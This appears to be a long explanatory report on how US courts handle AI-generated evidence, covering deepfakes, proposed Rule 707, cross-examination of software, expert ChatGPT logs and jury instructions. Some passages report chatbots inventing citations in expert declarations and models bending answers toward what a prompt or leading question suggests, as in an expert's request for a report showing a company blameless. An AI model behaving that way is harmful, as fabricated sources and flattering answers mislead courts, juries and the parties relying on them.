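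Shapiro asked how anyone could make the initial showing if the best fakes are undetectable. Capra replied that there might be other signs, such as which device the file came from and whether it was stored with genuine files. The day after the October meeting, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had warned that deepfakes could be a challenge for courts. If software cannot identify fakes, evidence of a file's history will matter more than its appearance.

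The draft is on hold partly because federal judges rarely see deepfake disputes. Of the 931 who answered a survey, 15 had faced a deepfake challenge. Only 45% of the judges surveyed responded, and the survey could not count fakes that nobody noticed. It also left out state family courts, where Judge Jesse Furman, the Committee's chair, thinks such disputes may appear sooner.

### How courts have ruled without a new rule

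In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 dispute over a family trust in upstate New York, a damages expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculations but could not remember what he had asked it or say what sources it used. Judge Jonathan Schopf, who was deciding the case without a jury, asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a particular index fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000.

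The answers should have been identical. They differed by only about 0.3%, which would change the outcome of few cases, but the variation gave the judge a reason to doubt a tool whose reliability nobody had tried to prove. The missing prompt was a more serious fault because without it the other side could not repeat what the expert had done. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it and that such evidence should face a *Frye* hearing.

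He also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and it replied that experts should verify them. That was good advice, but a chatbot's answer to this question is not evidence about its accuracy, whatever the answer.

In **Washington v. Puloka**, the defendant offered phone footage that a video editor had sharpened with AI software. Joshua Puloka was accused of killing three people outside a bar near Seattle. A forensic analyst for the prosecution found that the software had increased the number of pixels about sixteenfold. The added detail was the software's estimate of what should be there. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2025), the court required proof that forensic video specialists generally accepted the method and that it was reliable, and excluded the video in March 2024.

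The ruling did not affect the original footage, so the defense lost only the sharpened version. Still, the case shows that strict screening will not always favor the accused. A poor defendant may find it harder than a police laboratory to pay for a validation study.

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal case about Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, the state relied on a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. The declaration, which he drafted with the help of GPT-4o, cited two articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. In January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected version. She accepted that Hancock was qualified, but wrote that the false citations had destroyed his credibility with the court.

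Other judges have removed only the affected part. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, a data scientist at the AI company Anthropic submitted a declaration that cited a real article but gave it an invented title and authors. Anthropic said its chatbot, Claude, had introduced the errors while formatting the citation. In May 2025, the magistrate judge struck the paragraph that relied on the citation and kept the rest of the declaration, though she said the mistake had hurt the witness's credibility overall.

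These two rulings can be reconciled. An invented source is strong evidence that the expert did not check the work, but weaker evidence that the main conclusion is false. How much the invented source undermines the opinion depends on how much of the argument rests on it. Exclusion also discourages other experts from being careless, so a judge who cares most about deterrence will exclude more testimony than a judge who cares only about whether the opinion is right.

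Some uses of AI have made no difference to admissibility. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, a 2025 federal case in New York, the dispute involved an allegedly defective splitting maul, a heavy tool for chopping wood. After writing his report, an expert asked ChatGPT about the best way to attach a hammer head to its handle, and the answer agreed with his opinion. The judge admitted his testimony because nothing suggested that the chatbot had produced the opinion or made it less reliable. The ruling seems right, provided the expert gets no credit for the agreement. Chatbots tend to favor an opinion stated in the prompt, so their confirmation may add very little even when the expert is correct.

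In all of these cases, the use of AI became known before the judge ruled. Experts disclosed it, opponents checked the citations, or a party openly offered AI-enhanced evidence. None of the rulings shows how courts treat AI assistance that nobody mentions, which is probably more common.

**State rules.** States can act without waiting for the federal committee. A Louisiana law that took effect in August 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. This check could catch a fake video, but genuine output from an untested program could pass it. *Weber* goes further on disclosure, but it is one trial judge's decision and does not bind other New York courts. Many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones, so the federal delay could slow reform in state courts, which try most American criminal cases.

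### Do judges screen better than jurors?

Screening moves the decision from jurors without technical training to a judge who usually has none either. Judges are no better than other people at spotting liars, and a judge sitting alone accepted Horizon's figures in Lee Castleton's case. The question is whether judges are better at evaluating methods.

*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges about the *Daubert* factors. Most thought the factors were useful, but only about one in twenty clearly understood what an error rate was or what it meant for a theory to be testable. Interviewers asked the judges to explain these ideas without preparation, which is harder than applying them with the help of briefs from both sides.

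Kovera and McAuliff (2000) avoided this problem by giving Florida judges a description of a psychological study and asking whether they would admit testimony based on it. Some versions of the study were sound, while others had a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws did not reliably affect whether the judges would admit the testimony. People worry that jurors will also fail to tell sound evidence from flawed evidence. However, the judges were reading about psychology and had no opposing expert to point out the flaw.

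Judges have advantages over jurors that don't depend on skill. They can read the validation study before trial, order a party to hand over records, hear from experts for both sides and take weeks to decide. They must often give reasons, which an appeals court can review. Capra added that judges are "repeat players" who will learn from one case to the next, whereas most jurors serve once. Judges have had little to learn from so far, though, and one who never finds out whether an admitted result was wrong may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

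Even a mediocre screen helps if it excludes unreliable evidence more often than reliable evidence. Suppose parties offer 100 AI outputs, of which 70 are reliable and 30 are not. A judge who admits 90% of the reliable outputs and 50% of the unreliable ones lets in 63 reliable outputs and 15 unreliable ones. The unreliable share falls from 30% of what the parties offer to about 19% of what the jury hears. But the judge also excludes seven reliable outputs, any of which might have cleared an innocent person. If the judge admitted reliable and unreliable outputs at the same rate, as the Florida judges roughly did with psychological studies, the jury would hear less evidence, and 30% of it would still be unreliable.

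A ruling that admits a program's output can also affect later cases, because lawyers cite it in other courts and judges may rely on it without looking at the tests again. A jury's mistake about a program normally affects only the people in that trial.

Screening protects jurors best when it sets clear requirements that a judge can easily check. A judge can see that a party has no study on blurred images, or cannot produce its prompts, without understanding neural networks. Deciding whether an elaborate study used the right population is much harder, and an impressive expert may sway a judge as well as a jury. So the tests in the draft note would probably work better as a list of documents the proponent must produce than as topics for the judge to weigh.

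Exclusion rules help less when the judge is also the fact-finder. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested sitting judges and found that many could not disregard inadmissible evidence. A judge who excludes a facial-recognition match as too unreliable may still be influenced by it when deciding whether the defendant was the robber.

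## Cross-examining a machine and the people behind it

Once a judge admits AI output, the opponent has to expose its faults to the jury, and American lawyers rely mainly on cross-examination to do that. The law protects their chance to question human sources in two ways. The hearsay rule keeps out many statements by people who do not come to court, and the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives a criminal defendant the right to be "confronted with the witnesses against him". Courts treat both as rules about people, so neither does much to help lawyers challenge a machine's output.

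### Why a program is not a declarant

Under Rule 801, hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove what it asserts. Only a person, whom the rule calls the declarant, can make such a statement. If a bystander tells a police officer that a van ran a red light, the officer usually cannot repeat the remark in court to prove that it did. If a traffic camera's software labels the van as running the light, the hearsay rule does not apply to the label, even though the jury would have to trust an absent source in either case.

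In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Google Earth case, the defense lawyer could question a border agent about her GPS reading, but the prosecution called nobody who could explain how Google Earth had produced the image. The appeals court said that a tack marking a location on the image would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labeled it. Because the program had placed this one, no person had made a statement, so the court held that the tack was not hearsay and that admitting the image did not violate the right to confrontation.

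Leaving a program's output outside the hearsay rule makes some sense, because excluding the output would not make it possible to cross-examine the program. The hearsay rule is therefore the wrong tool for checking the output, but that is no reason to leave the output unchecked. The rule still covers human statements inside a computer record. If a technician who never testifies typed the sample numbers into a DNA program, the opponent can at least object to those entries as hearsay.

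The right to confrontation is narrower because only defendants in criminal cases have it. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), it has also covered only "testimonial" statements, roughly those that people make to help prove a crime. An analyst's laboratory report written for a prosecution usually counts as testimonial.

New York's highest court considered whether software could qualify as a witness in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). A jury had convicted John Wakefield of strangling a man after TrueAllele, one of the two DNA programs in the *Hillary* case, linked him to the scene. His lawyers argued that the program's source code was the real witness and that they needed to see it. The court disagreed, holding that nobody can cross-examine source code and that the defense had been able to confront the right person because TrueAllele's creator, Mark Perlin, testified.

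A developer in the witness box is much better than nobody, since a lawyer can ask about the program's assumptions and the developer's financial interest in its success. But a developer may not know about a bug. The jury convicted Seema Misra even though a Fujitsu engineer answered questions about Horizon at her trial. In many cases the only witness is a laboratory analyst who runs the program but did not design it.

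*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) concerned a human analyst who tested suspected drugs and then left the state laboratory. A different analyst used her notes and report to tell the jury what the drugs were, as his own opinion. The Supreme Court held that her statements supported his opinion only if they were true, so the prosecution was using them as proof of what they asserted. The defendant had a right to question her if her statements were testimonial, which the Court left to the Arizona courts to decide.

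The same reasoning seems to apply to an expert who repeats a program's result, because the expert's opinion depends on that result being correct. Courts are unlikely to extend it that far while they regard only people as witnesses. *Smith* may still help defendants question the people who work with a program. For example, an analyst often has to enter the number of people who contributed to a sample into DNA software, and a wrong number can change the result. If a colleague relays that choice to the jury, the defense can argue that the analyst who made it must testify.

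### Face searches the jury never hears about

A more basic complaint from defense lawyers and civil liberties groups is that police often use facial recognition to find a suspect and prosecutors then leave it out of the trial. An officer runs a search, puts the suggested person's photograph in a lineup, and shows the lineup to an eyewitness. If the eyewitness picks that person, the prosecution can call the eyewitness and say nothing about the software.

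The eyewitness takes an oath and faces cross-examination, so the trial meets every traditional requirement. But the questions test only how well the eyewitness saw and remembered the robber, not how the defendant became a suspect. The software picked the defendant out of a large database for looking like the robber, and an innocent person picked that way is especially easy to mistake for the robber. Proposed Rule 707 would not help either, since nobody offers the search as evidence.

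In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched an image from the shop's security camera to an old driver's license photograph. A security contractor had picked him from a photo lineup, but she had seen the thief only on the recording. Prosecutors dropped the case. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a photo lineup that directly follows a facial recognition search.

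A New Jersey appeals court dealt with the problem by ordering disclosure in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). After an armed robbery at a store, detectives sent a security camera image to the New York Police Department, whose facial-recognition unit named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then chose his photograph. His lawyers asked for details of the search, and the trial judge refused. The appeals court reversed that decision and ordered the prosecution to hand over information that included:

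- the name of the software, its source code and its error rates
- the original image and any edited copies
- the other candidates that the software had suggested
- the analyst's report and qualifications

Some of these items are useful without technical knowledge. If the software ranked three other men above Arteaga, a lawyer can ask the detective why nobody investigated them. If the analyst brightened or altered the image before searching, a jury can compare the two versions. The error rates are harder to interpret, because their meaning depends on how many faces the police searched and how clear the image was.

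The decision is binding only in New Jersey, and it helps only defendants who know about the search. A defense lawyer whose file contains only an eyewitness identification may never think to ask whether a search was run.

### Whether cross-examination helps jurors

Even when a lawyer has found a flaw in an expert's evidence, jurors may not understand it or care. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) tested this with mock juries who heard a plaintiff's expert and a defense expert disagree. One expert relied on strong research and the other on weak research. Every juror heard a cross-examination about matters such as the experts' credentials, and half also heard questions that exposed the flaws in the weaker research. All the jurors gave verdicts before and after deliberating as a group.

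Salerno and colleagues counted a verdict as accurate if it favored the expert whose research was stronger. The questions about the research made individual jurors more accurate by helping them notice the difference in quality between the two experts. People who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists measure with a questionnaire, were also more accurate. Both results fit the two-route theory of persuasion.

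Deliberation worked less predictably. Juries were more likely to reach the accurate verdict when the members who already favored it talked more about the experts' credentials and other surface matters, and less about the research. Salerno and colleagues suggest that these arguments won over jurors who could not or would not follow the science. But surface arguments could presumably also help a juror who favored the weaker expert. And because the researchers did not assign what jurors said, something else about the successful juries may explain the result.

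Group discussion can also introduce biases. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by McKimmie and colleagues in which an expert's gender affected mock jurors only after they had deliberated.

Earlier research on cross-examination was less encouraging. In a 1999 experiment on a claim of workplace harassment, Margaret Bull Kovera, Bradley McAuliff and Kellye Hebert found that a scientifically informed cross-examination did little to help mock jurors recognize a flawed study. In 2015, Jacqueline Austin and Kovera found that such cross-examination did help when the flaw was a missing control group. Some flaws may be easier to explain than others. A lawyer can explain in a sentence why a drug trial needs patients who did not take the drug, but explaining why a study measured the wrong thing takes much longer.

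In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the flaw into the script and gave the lawyer the right questions. A lawyer facing an AI system has to find the flaw first, and many of the faults that Roth calls "black box dangers" can't be seen in the output. Without test results or a log, the lawyer may have only superficial questions to ask, such as who paid for the software. Those questions can make jurors more suspicious of a machine whether or not it is right.

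### Questioning a chatbot live

A court could let lawyers question a chatbot directly, which would look a lot like cross-examination. But cross-examination tests a human witness partly by asking about the same memory in different ways. When Melvin Porter gave conflicting accounts in *California v. Green*, at least one had to be wrong about something he had experienced, so it made sense to ask why his story had changed.

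A language model that wrote a crash report in March usually has no memory of writing it by October. A lawyer can paste the report into a new conversation and ask why the model concluded that the driver was at fault, but the model will write a new explanation based on the pasted text. That explanation may have little to do with what produced the original conclusion. The company may also have replaced the model in the meantime.

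A contradiction is also harder to interpret. Models sometimes give different answers to an identical question, and they tend to shift toward whatever answer the question suggests. Cross-examination consists largely of leading questions, so a lawyer could probably get some useful-sounding concessions from a model whose first answer was right. The other side's lawyer could then use friendlier questions to get the first answer back.

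Suppose a chatbot backs down from 60% of its wrong answers when a lawyer challenges them, and from 50% of its right ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so a jury that sees it back down should regard the answer as only slightly more likely to be wrong than before. This is about as informative as an observer's opinion that a human witness is lying. Jurors would probably give the chatbot's reversal much more weight, because they know that people do not usually abandon a true story after a few hostile questions.

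A chatbot has no fee, friendship or reputation for a lawyer to ask about, and the threat of a perjury charge has no effect on it. The people who built it, chose it and wrote its prompts do have interests, so it makes more sense to question them about bias.

In *Matter of Weber*, the New York trust dispute, the expert's testimony was more revealing than Copilot's answer about its own reliability. Besides lacking the prompts, the testimony did not address fund fees or taxes, as Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), a law firm's review of recent cases, points out. Fees and taxes can change a calculation of investment losses much more than the 0.3% variation in Copilot's answers.

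Unlike a human witness, a model can answer the same question 1,000 times in separate conversations without its earlier answers affecting later ones. A lawyer can change one fact at a time and count how often the conclusion changes. This is a good way to test a model, but jurors don't need to watch it. The parties can run the test before trial and give jurors a summary of the results, with a witness who can explain how they ran it.

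### Testing the system before trial

An opponent needs access to a system to test it. Roth proposes that each side should be able to examine an important machine source before trial and attack its credibility at trial, much as it could attack an absent person's. For example, Roth suggests a duty to hand over a machine's earlier outputs, similar to the duty of prosecutors in federal cases to hand over their witnesses' earlier statements on the subject of their testimony.

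Those outputs would be useful when a system's answers ought to agree. If a face-matching program compared the same two photographs on Tuesday and Wednesday and gave the defendant a high score the first time and a low score the second, the jury should know. A breath tester's results from the weeks before an arrest could show that its readings had started to drift. A few conflicting answers from a chatbot prove less, so the opponent needs to know how many times someone asked the question and how often each answer came up.

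Lawyers have fought hardest over source code. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered that a murder defendant's experts be given access to TrueAllele's code, with protection for the company's trade secrets. The company had objected that reading the program's roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years.

That estimate assumes that a reviewer must read everything, but a skilled one could concentrate on the parts that matter to the case. Still, it shows why a right to see the code may be less valuable than a right to run the program. With a working copy, the defense could enter DNA mixtures with known contributors and count the mistakes. It could also change one assumption, such as the number of contributors, and see whether the defendant still matched. A laboratory can do this in days if the license allows it. The notice requirement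 in the redrafted Rule 707 would give the opponent time for such tests.

Running the program will not find every fault. Ordinary tests may miss a bug that appears only under rare conditions, while a reviewer who reads the right part of the code could see it at once. Doing both would give the best evidence, but few defendants can afford that.

For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Angela Jin and Niloufar Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people who work in American public defense about software such as facial recognition, gunshot detectors and DNA programs. The interviewees had trouble finding out how companies had built the tools and how police had used them. They also struggled to get the expert help they needed, and felt that judges and jurors accepted the software's results uncritically.

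These were a small number of people from one side of the system, and the study does not measure how often the software was wrong. But it suggests that cost and secrecy make each other worse. A defender who wants a judge to pay for an expert or order disclosure usually has to point to a specific problem, but may need the expert and the disclosure to find it. Most American criminal cases also end in guilty pleas, often before anyone has had time to test anything.

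### The 3M expert and his ChatGPT log

Prompts are much cheaper to examine than source code, and a jury can understand them. The litigation over the 2020 explosion at Watson Grinding in Houston shows how damaging prompts can be. 3M was a defendant because a subsidiary, Detcon, had serviced the factory's gas detectors. In a July 2026 filing, 3M said it had sold Detcon in August 2019, five months before the explosion, and that more than 1,900 claimants had sued various defendants.

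3M hired Josh Autenrieth, a mechanical engineer, to assess whether the work on the detectors had been good enough. He charged $475 an hour, and his 30-page report cost $90,000, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026).

According to *AI prompts in discovery* (Swift, 2026), Autenrieth began the report on June 10, 2026, by asking ChatGPT to "create an exceptional expert witness report" defending 3M's standard of care, and to show that 3M was "0% at fault". Seventeen minutes later he had a draft. It opened in neutral language, said that dividing legal fault was a matter for the court, and concluded that 3M had "0% technical causative responsibility".

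In the same prompt, Autenrieth also asked ChatGPT to show how his background suited him to give the opinion, according to Irish Legal News' *Expert witness' exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use*. Jurors give weight to an expert's experience, so this part of the report could have been persuasive too. In another exchange, he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

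A plaintiffs' lawyer noticed that a five-page document called a "citation overlay" read like AI writing. The lawyers paused Autenrieth's deposition (pretrial questioning under oath) for three hours while he gathered his ChatGPT conversations, which came to about 350 pages. Large parts of his report were identical to what ChatGPT had first produced.

3M tried to disqualify its own expert. If it had succeeded, or had not called him, the jury might never have heard about the log, so the plaintiffs called him themselves. He admitted that ChatGPT had written most of the report but stood by his qualifications. Irish Legal News reports that ChatGPT wrote 85% to 90% of it, which fits the plaintiffs' claim of more than 80%. The exact share matters less than the instruction to reach a particular conclusion.

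The log made Autenrieth's report nearly worthless as independent support for 3M, because a chatbot asked to show that a company is blameless will probably write a report saying so whether or not it's true. But the log did not prove the conclusion wrong, and another jury had cleared 3M a month before he wrote the prompt.

### What the verdict can tell us

The jury heard three weeks of testimony and deliberated for nearly three days. *Jury Finds 3M Partially Responsible for Fatal 2020 Explosion, Awards $62.3M* (Casady, 2026) reports that jurors sent the judge four notes saying they were deadlocked 9 to 3. On August 10, 2026, they found 3M partly responsible.

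Casady puts the award at $62.3 million for 30 plaintiffs, while Arnold & Itkin's *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), a press release by a plaintiffs' law firm, puts it at $61.5 million for 24 survivors. Some news reports round the lower figure to $61 million. The firm was probably counting only its own clients, which would leave about $800,000 for the other six plaintiffs.

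3M may have to pay only part of the amount, although Swift writes that the jury ordered it to pay all of it. The jury found 3M 30% responsible. Under Texas law, a defendant whose share is 50% or less normally pays only that share, which here would be about $18.5 million before interest and other adjustments. 3M plans to appeal.

The log may not be why 3M lost, because three earlier juries had considered the same explosion without it. In June 2025, a jury awarded $37.9 million to five victims (Jones, 2025, *Jury awards $38 million to 5 victims*). That November, another awarded more than $118 million to seven (Moye Law Firm, 2025, *Jury Awards $118 Million to Victims of Watson Grinding Explosion*). In May 2026, a third took less than five hours to clear 3M unanimously (Casady, 2026, *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial*). The plaintiffs in that trial were owners of businesses and property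 (Martínez, 2026, *Jury Says 3M Not Liable In Texas Explosion*).

| Verdict | Did jurors hear about the ChatGPT log? | Finding on 3M |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | No | Partly responsible |
| November 2025 | No | 49% responsible |
| May 2026 | No | Not responsible |
| August 2026 | Yes | 30% responsible |

Two of the three juries that could not have known about the log found 3M partly responsible. If that is the normal rate, the fourth jury had about a 67% chance of doing the same even if the log had no effect. If the log made that finding certain, the finding would be only 1.5 times as likely (1 ÷ 0.67). Three trials are also far too few to establish a normal rate.

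The jury that heard about the log also gave 3M a smaller share of the blame than the November jury did. The log may not explain the difference, since each trial had different plaintiffs and may have had different evidence. The deadlock makes the verdict even harder to interpret. Texas usually requires ten of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case, so at 9 to 3 the jury needed only one more vote. That juror could have been swayed by the log, the gas detectors or a wish to finish deliberating.

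### When nobody kept the prompts

Autenrieth's log came to light because a lawyer recognized AI-written text and the conversations still existed. In a federal case in Connecticut, some of an expert's AI prompts were not saved. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell over a fuel terminal in New Haven and hired the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes as an expert. Her research assistant used GPT-4o to filter a collection of documents, and she testified that she had used "AI as a sieve" to find the relevant ones.

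Using a model to select documents is different from having a chatbot write the report. Oreskes could have read every selected document carefully and described them all accurately, and still been wrong if the model had left out documents that contradicted her opinion. Neither she nor a cross-examiner would know what was missing. With the prompts, Shell could rerun the filter and check what it rejected.

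In May 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the group to disclose the prompts that Oreskes and her team had used. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal decision of its kind. The group had told Shell it had stored no experimental prompts. According to Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata*, the order required the group to disclose any further prompts or formally confirm, after a diligent search, that there were none. The order did not cover all of the model's replies.

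Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November 2026. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), he held that prompts used to choose an expert's documents are part of the basis for her opinions. Federal civil procedure rules already require an expert's report to include that basis, so under this ruling the other side should not have to ask for the prompts. The group has until December 18 to comply. Other federal judges do not have to follow the decision, but it gives them a simple reason to reach the same result.

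Experts who must disclose their prompts could also learn to write more careful ones. Swift predicts that people will stop using AI on company accounts, or will ask a model for five ways to frame the issue and pick the one they wanted. In the second case, the log would contain a neutral question and five answers, with no instruction to clear anyone. An opponent could still see that the expert had chosen the most favorable answer, but only if the expert had kept the other four.

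Courts could require experts to save every prompt and answer from the day a party hires them. If the log was missing, the judge could exclude whatever part of the opinion the other side could no longer check. This rule would apply only to future work, so it would be fairer than presuming that an expert who cannot produce a log has something to hide. That presumption would be unfair to experts who did honest work before anyone expected to need the prompts.

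## Jury instructions, neutral experts and specialist tribunals

Saved prompts help most when a lawyer has someone to question about them. Under the redraft of proposed Rule 707, jurors might see AI output with no expert in the courtroom. The opponent could still call its own expert, produce studies that cast doubt on the output, or show that the system has produced contradictory outputs. But because nobody could cross-examine the output, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules suggests in its draft note that judges consider warning jurors that machine-generated evidence is subject to error, and that they should not assume it is reliable simply because a machine produced it.

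Warning jurors about AI testimony would cost almost nothing. American judges have given jurors similar warnings about eyewitnesses since the 1970s, and experiments on those warnings suggest what effect one about AI might have.

### How warnings about eyewitnesses fared

The most common of these warnings, the *Telfaire* instruction, tells jurors to consider factors such as whether the witness had a good opportunity to see the offender. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* (Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson, 2015) describes an early test in which mock jurors watched a trial with a strong or a weak identification. Without the instruction, 41% convicted on the strong identification and 3% on the weak one. The instruction reduced convictions on the strong identification to 7% and left those on the weak one at 3%. Jurors could already tell strong evidence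 from weak without the instruction, which mainly made them less willing to convict when the evidence was strong.

New Jersey's courts adopted a much fuller warning in 2012, called the Henderson instruction after the case that led to it. It explains that memory does not work like a video recording and describes what can go wrong in a police lineup. For example, an officer who knows which person is the suspect may reveal this to the witness.

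Papailiou and colleagues showed 335 people a 30-to-40-minute murder trial online. The strong and weak identifications differed in ten ways, several of which the new instruction covered. About half the participants heard that instruction, and the rest heard a brief standard one.

| Instruction | Guilty verdicts, weak identification | Guilty verdicts, strong identification |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 26% |
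| New Jersey | 9% | 12% |

The new instruction would prevent 14 convictions per 100 trials whether the identification was weak or strong, so it made people more skeptical without making them better at judging the evidence.

Participants in that experiment did not deliberate, but deliberation does not seem to make the instruction effective. In *Eyewitnesses in the courtroom* (2021), Bergold, Jones and colleagues showed an attempted rape trial to 79 mock juries of five to nine people, and the Henderson instruction had no effect on verdicts. No version of it affected verdicts in *Comparing the effectiveness of Henderson instructions and expert testimony* (Jones, Bergold and colleagues, 2017), which had 452 participants. In *Henderson Instructions*, a study of 468 adults, the instruction made people more skeptical of the identification but did not change their verdicts. Instructions from the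 Australian state of Victoria also did not help people tell good identifications from bad, according to *The effectiveness of judicial instructions on eyewitness evidence* (2020).

### Warnings that do more than lower trust

A warning that makes jurors doubt all machines equally could still prevent some wrongful convictions. People who would rather free the guilty than imprison the innocent may think such a warning worthwhile. But defendants also rely on software. In the *Hillary* case, one of the two DNA programs produced a result that did not support a match, and anyone who distrusted all such software would have discounted that result too.

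Jurors have even less reason to distrust machine evidence in general in civil cases, because doing so mostly shifts mistakes from one party to the other. It also leaves them relying on other evidence, perhaps an eyewitness who is wrong more often than the machine. A useful warning therefore has to lower jurors' belief in wrong outputs more than in right ones.

The wording in the draft note gives jurors no way to tell a well-tested program from an untested one, since it applies equally to both. A judge could instead tell them, for example, that the developer tested the software only on well-lit photographs and that the image in this case is dark. In the many states that do not let judges comment on the weight of evidence, this information might have to come from a witness or from a statement that both sides accept.

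Some experiments suggest that detailed teaching can help jurors tell strong testimony from weak. Papailiou and colleagues describe one in which 293 students read about a murder trial, some of them after seeing 24 slides on what makes an eyewitness reliable. Of those who saw the slides, 55% convicted when the testimony was strong and 16% when it was weak, compared with about 30% in both cases among those given standard instructions. However, the students read only a short written case, and it is unclear who would present such slides in a real trial.

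How jurors use an instruction may matter as much as its wording. In Berman's *Eyewitness Identification Jury Instructions*, mock jurors were most sensitive to the quality of an identification when they heard the full instruction and evaluated the evidence before choosing a verdict. A court could try this with AI output by having each juror write down, before deliberating, whether anyone had tested the program on similar material and how often it was wrong.

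Other research favors rewriting the instructions. *Improving the effectiveness of the Henderson instruction safeguard against unreliable eyewitness identification* found that a modified version made people more sensitive to how well the witness could see, while the original had no effect. In *Keep it simple*, part of the instruction was enough to make people rely less on an eyewitness's confidence in court, which is a poorer guide to accuracy than confidence right after the identification.

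Jurors may also respond better to a warning when they know the reason for it. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* reviews an experiment in which a judge told jurors to ignore some of the evidence. Fewer jurors convicted when the judge explained what was wrong with the evidence than when the judge gave a procedural reason for ignoring it. A warning that "this program often mistakes one brother for another" might therefore work better than a warning that "machines make mistakes".

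### When the expert admits that mistakes happen

The expert who presents a machine's output could also disclose its weaknesses. This can backfire. In Schweitzer's experiment, admitting possible error hurt bite-mark evidence but helped fingerprint evidence. Perhaps jurors who already trusted fingerprints took the admission as a sign of honesty. If jurors also start out trusting facial recognition, an expert who admits that the software sometimes fails could make a match more convincing.

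Some caveats take effect late. In another of Schweitzer's experiments, described in *Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018), the possibility of evidence pointing to innocence did not sway mock jurors at first but gained influence as they deliberated. Researchers could miss this effect if they ask for a verdict straight after the testimony, as happens in many experiments.

Softer wording may have little effect. In a 2020 study by Garrett and colleagues, people read about an attempted robbery in which a firearms examiner linked a bullet to the defendant's gun. When the examiner simply said that the gun had fired the bullet, 61% would have convicted. The figure was 60% when the examiner added that this was only "more likely than not". That phrase describes a probability just over 50%, far too low for a criminal conviction when there is hardly any other evidence. Convictions fell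 to 39% when the examiner said only that the gun could not be excluded.

### Help from people who work for neither side

Rule 706 lets a federal judge appoint an expert who works for neither side. The expert must report any findings to both parties, and either can question the expert before trial and in court. Public funds pay the fee in criminal cases, while in most civil cases the judge divides it between the parties.

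The best use of a neutral expert on AI output would be to test the program that produced it. A judge could ask the expert to run a face-matching program on 1,000 pairs of images as dark as the one in the case and count the mistakes. That would help a defendant who could not afford a test, and jurors would not have to choose between experts paid by opposing sides. If the vendor refused access, the judge could weigh the refusal when deciding whether to admit the output.

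A thorough neutral review can be slow. In 1996, Judge Sam Pointer, who oversaw thousands of federal lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to examine whether the implants caused disease. They took about two years to report that the evidence did not show a link. A review on that scale makes sense for a program that appears in thousands of cases, but not for one expert's use of a chatbot.

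Neutral experts may not improve jurors' judgment either. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* reports that expert testimony about eyewitnesses made jurors more skeptical in 10 of 12 studies before 1995, but made them better at telling good evidence from bad in only two of the eight studies that could measure this. The federal judge Jed Rakoff describes later results as mixed. A neutral expert who explains how AI can fail might have the same effect on jurors as a general warning. Jurors might also question a court's expert less than a party's, which would make the court expert's mistakes more dangerous.

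Some judges consult a technical adviser, a specialist who explains the science to them privately and does not testify. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court accepted that a judge could use an economist this way when calculating damages. An adviser could help a judge understand a validation study, but would not help jurors. The parties may never learn exactly what the adviser said, which makes mistakes hard to correct.

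Courts in Australia and England sometimes have opposing experts testify together. The experts usually write a statement of where they agree and disagree, and then the judge leads a discussion of the disagreements. In *Hillary*, experts on STRmix and TrueAllele could have compared the two programs' assumptions to find the ones behind the opposite results. Judges mostly use this method when they sit without a jury. Jurors might side with the more fluent expert even if that expert is wrong.

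Some judges let jurors submit written questions for a witness. The Advisory Committee drafted safeguards for this as an amendment to Rule 611, but members of the committee that oversees it feared that a rule would encourage juror questions. The safeguards went into the Benchbook, a guide for federal trial judges, instead. Questions can reveal what jurors have misunderstood while there is still time to explain it. They can also expose a weakness in the evidence, as the question from Suzanne Palmer's jury did in one of the Horizon cases. But a juror who asks questions may start to take sides, and a question about a printed face match is of little use if the only witness is an officer who ran the search but can't explain how the software works.

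### Using a language model to assess the evidence

A language model would cost far less than a court-appointed expert. In *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (2025), Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues gave Garrett's robbery case to a 2024 version of GPT-4o and collected 5,600 responses. The model convicted in 9.4% of them, whereas 50.4% of the people in the original study convicted. The table shows five of the seven conclusions the examiner gave in different versions of the case.

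| Examiner's conclusion | People voting guilty | GPT-4o responses voting guilty | People's average estimate that the defendant fired | GPT-4o's average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 21% | 0% | 38% | 40% |
| Gun cannot be excluded | 39% | 0.3% | 59% | 51% |
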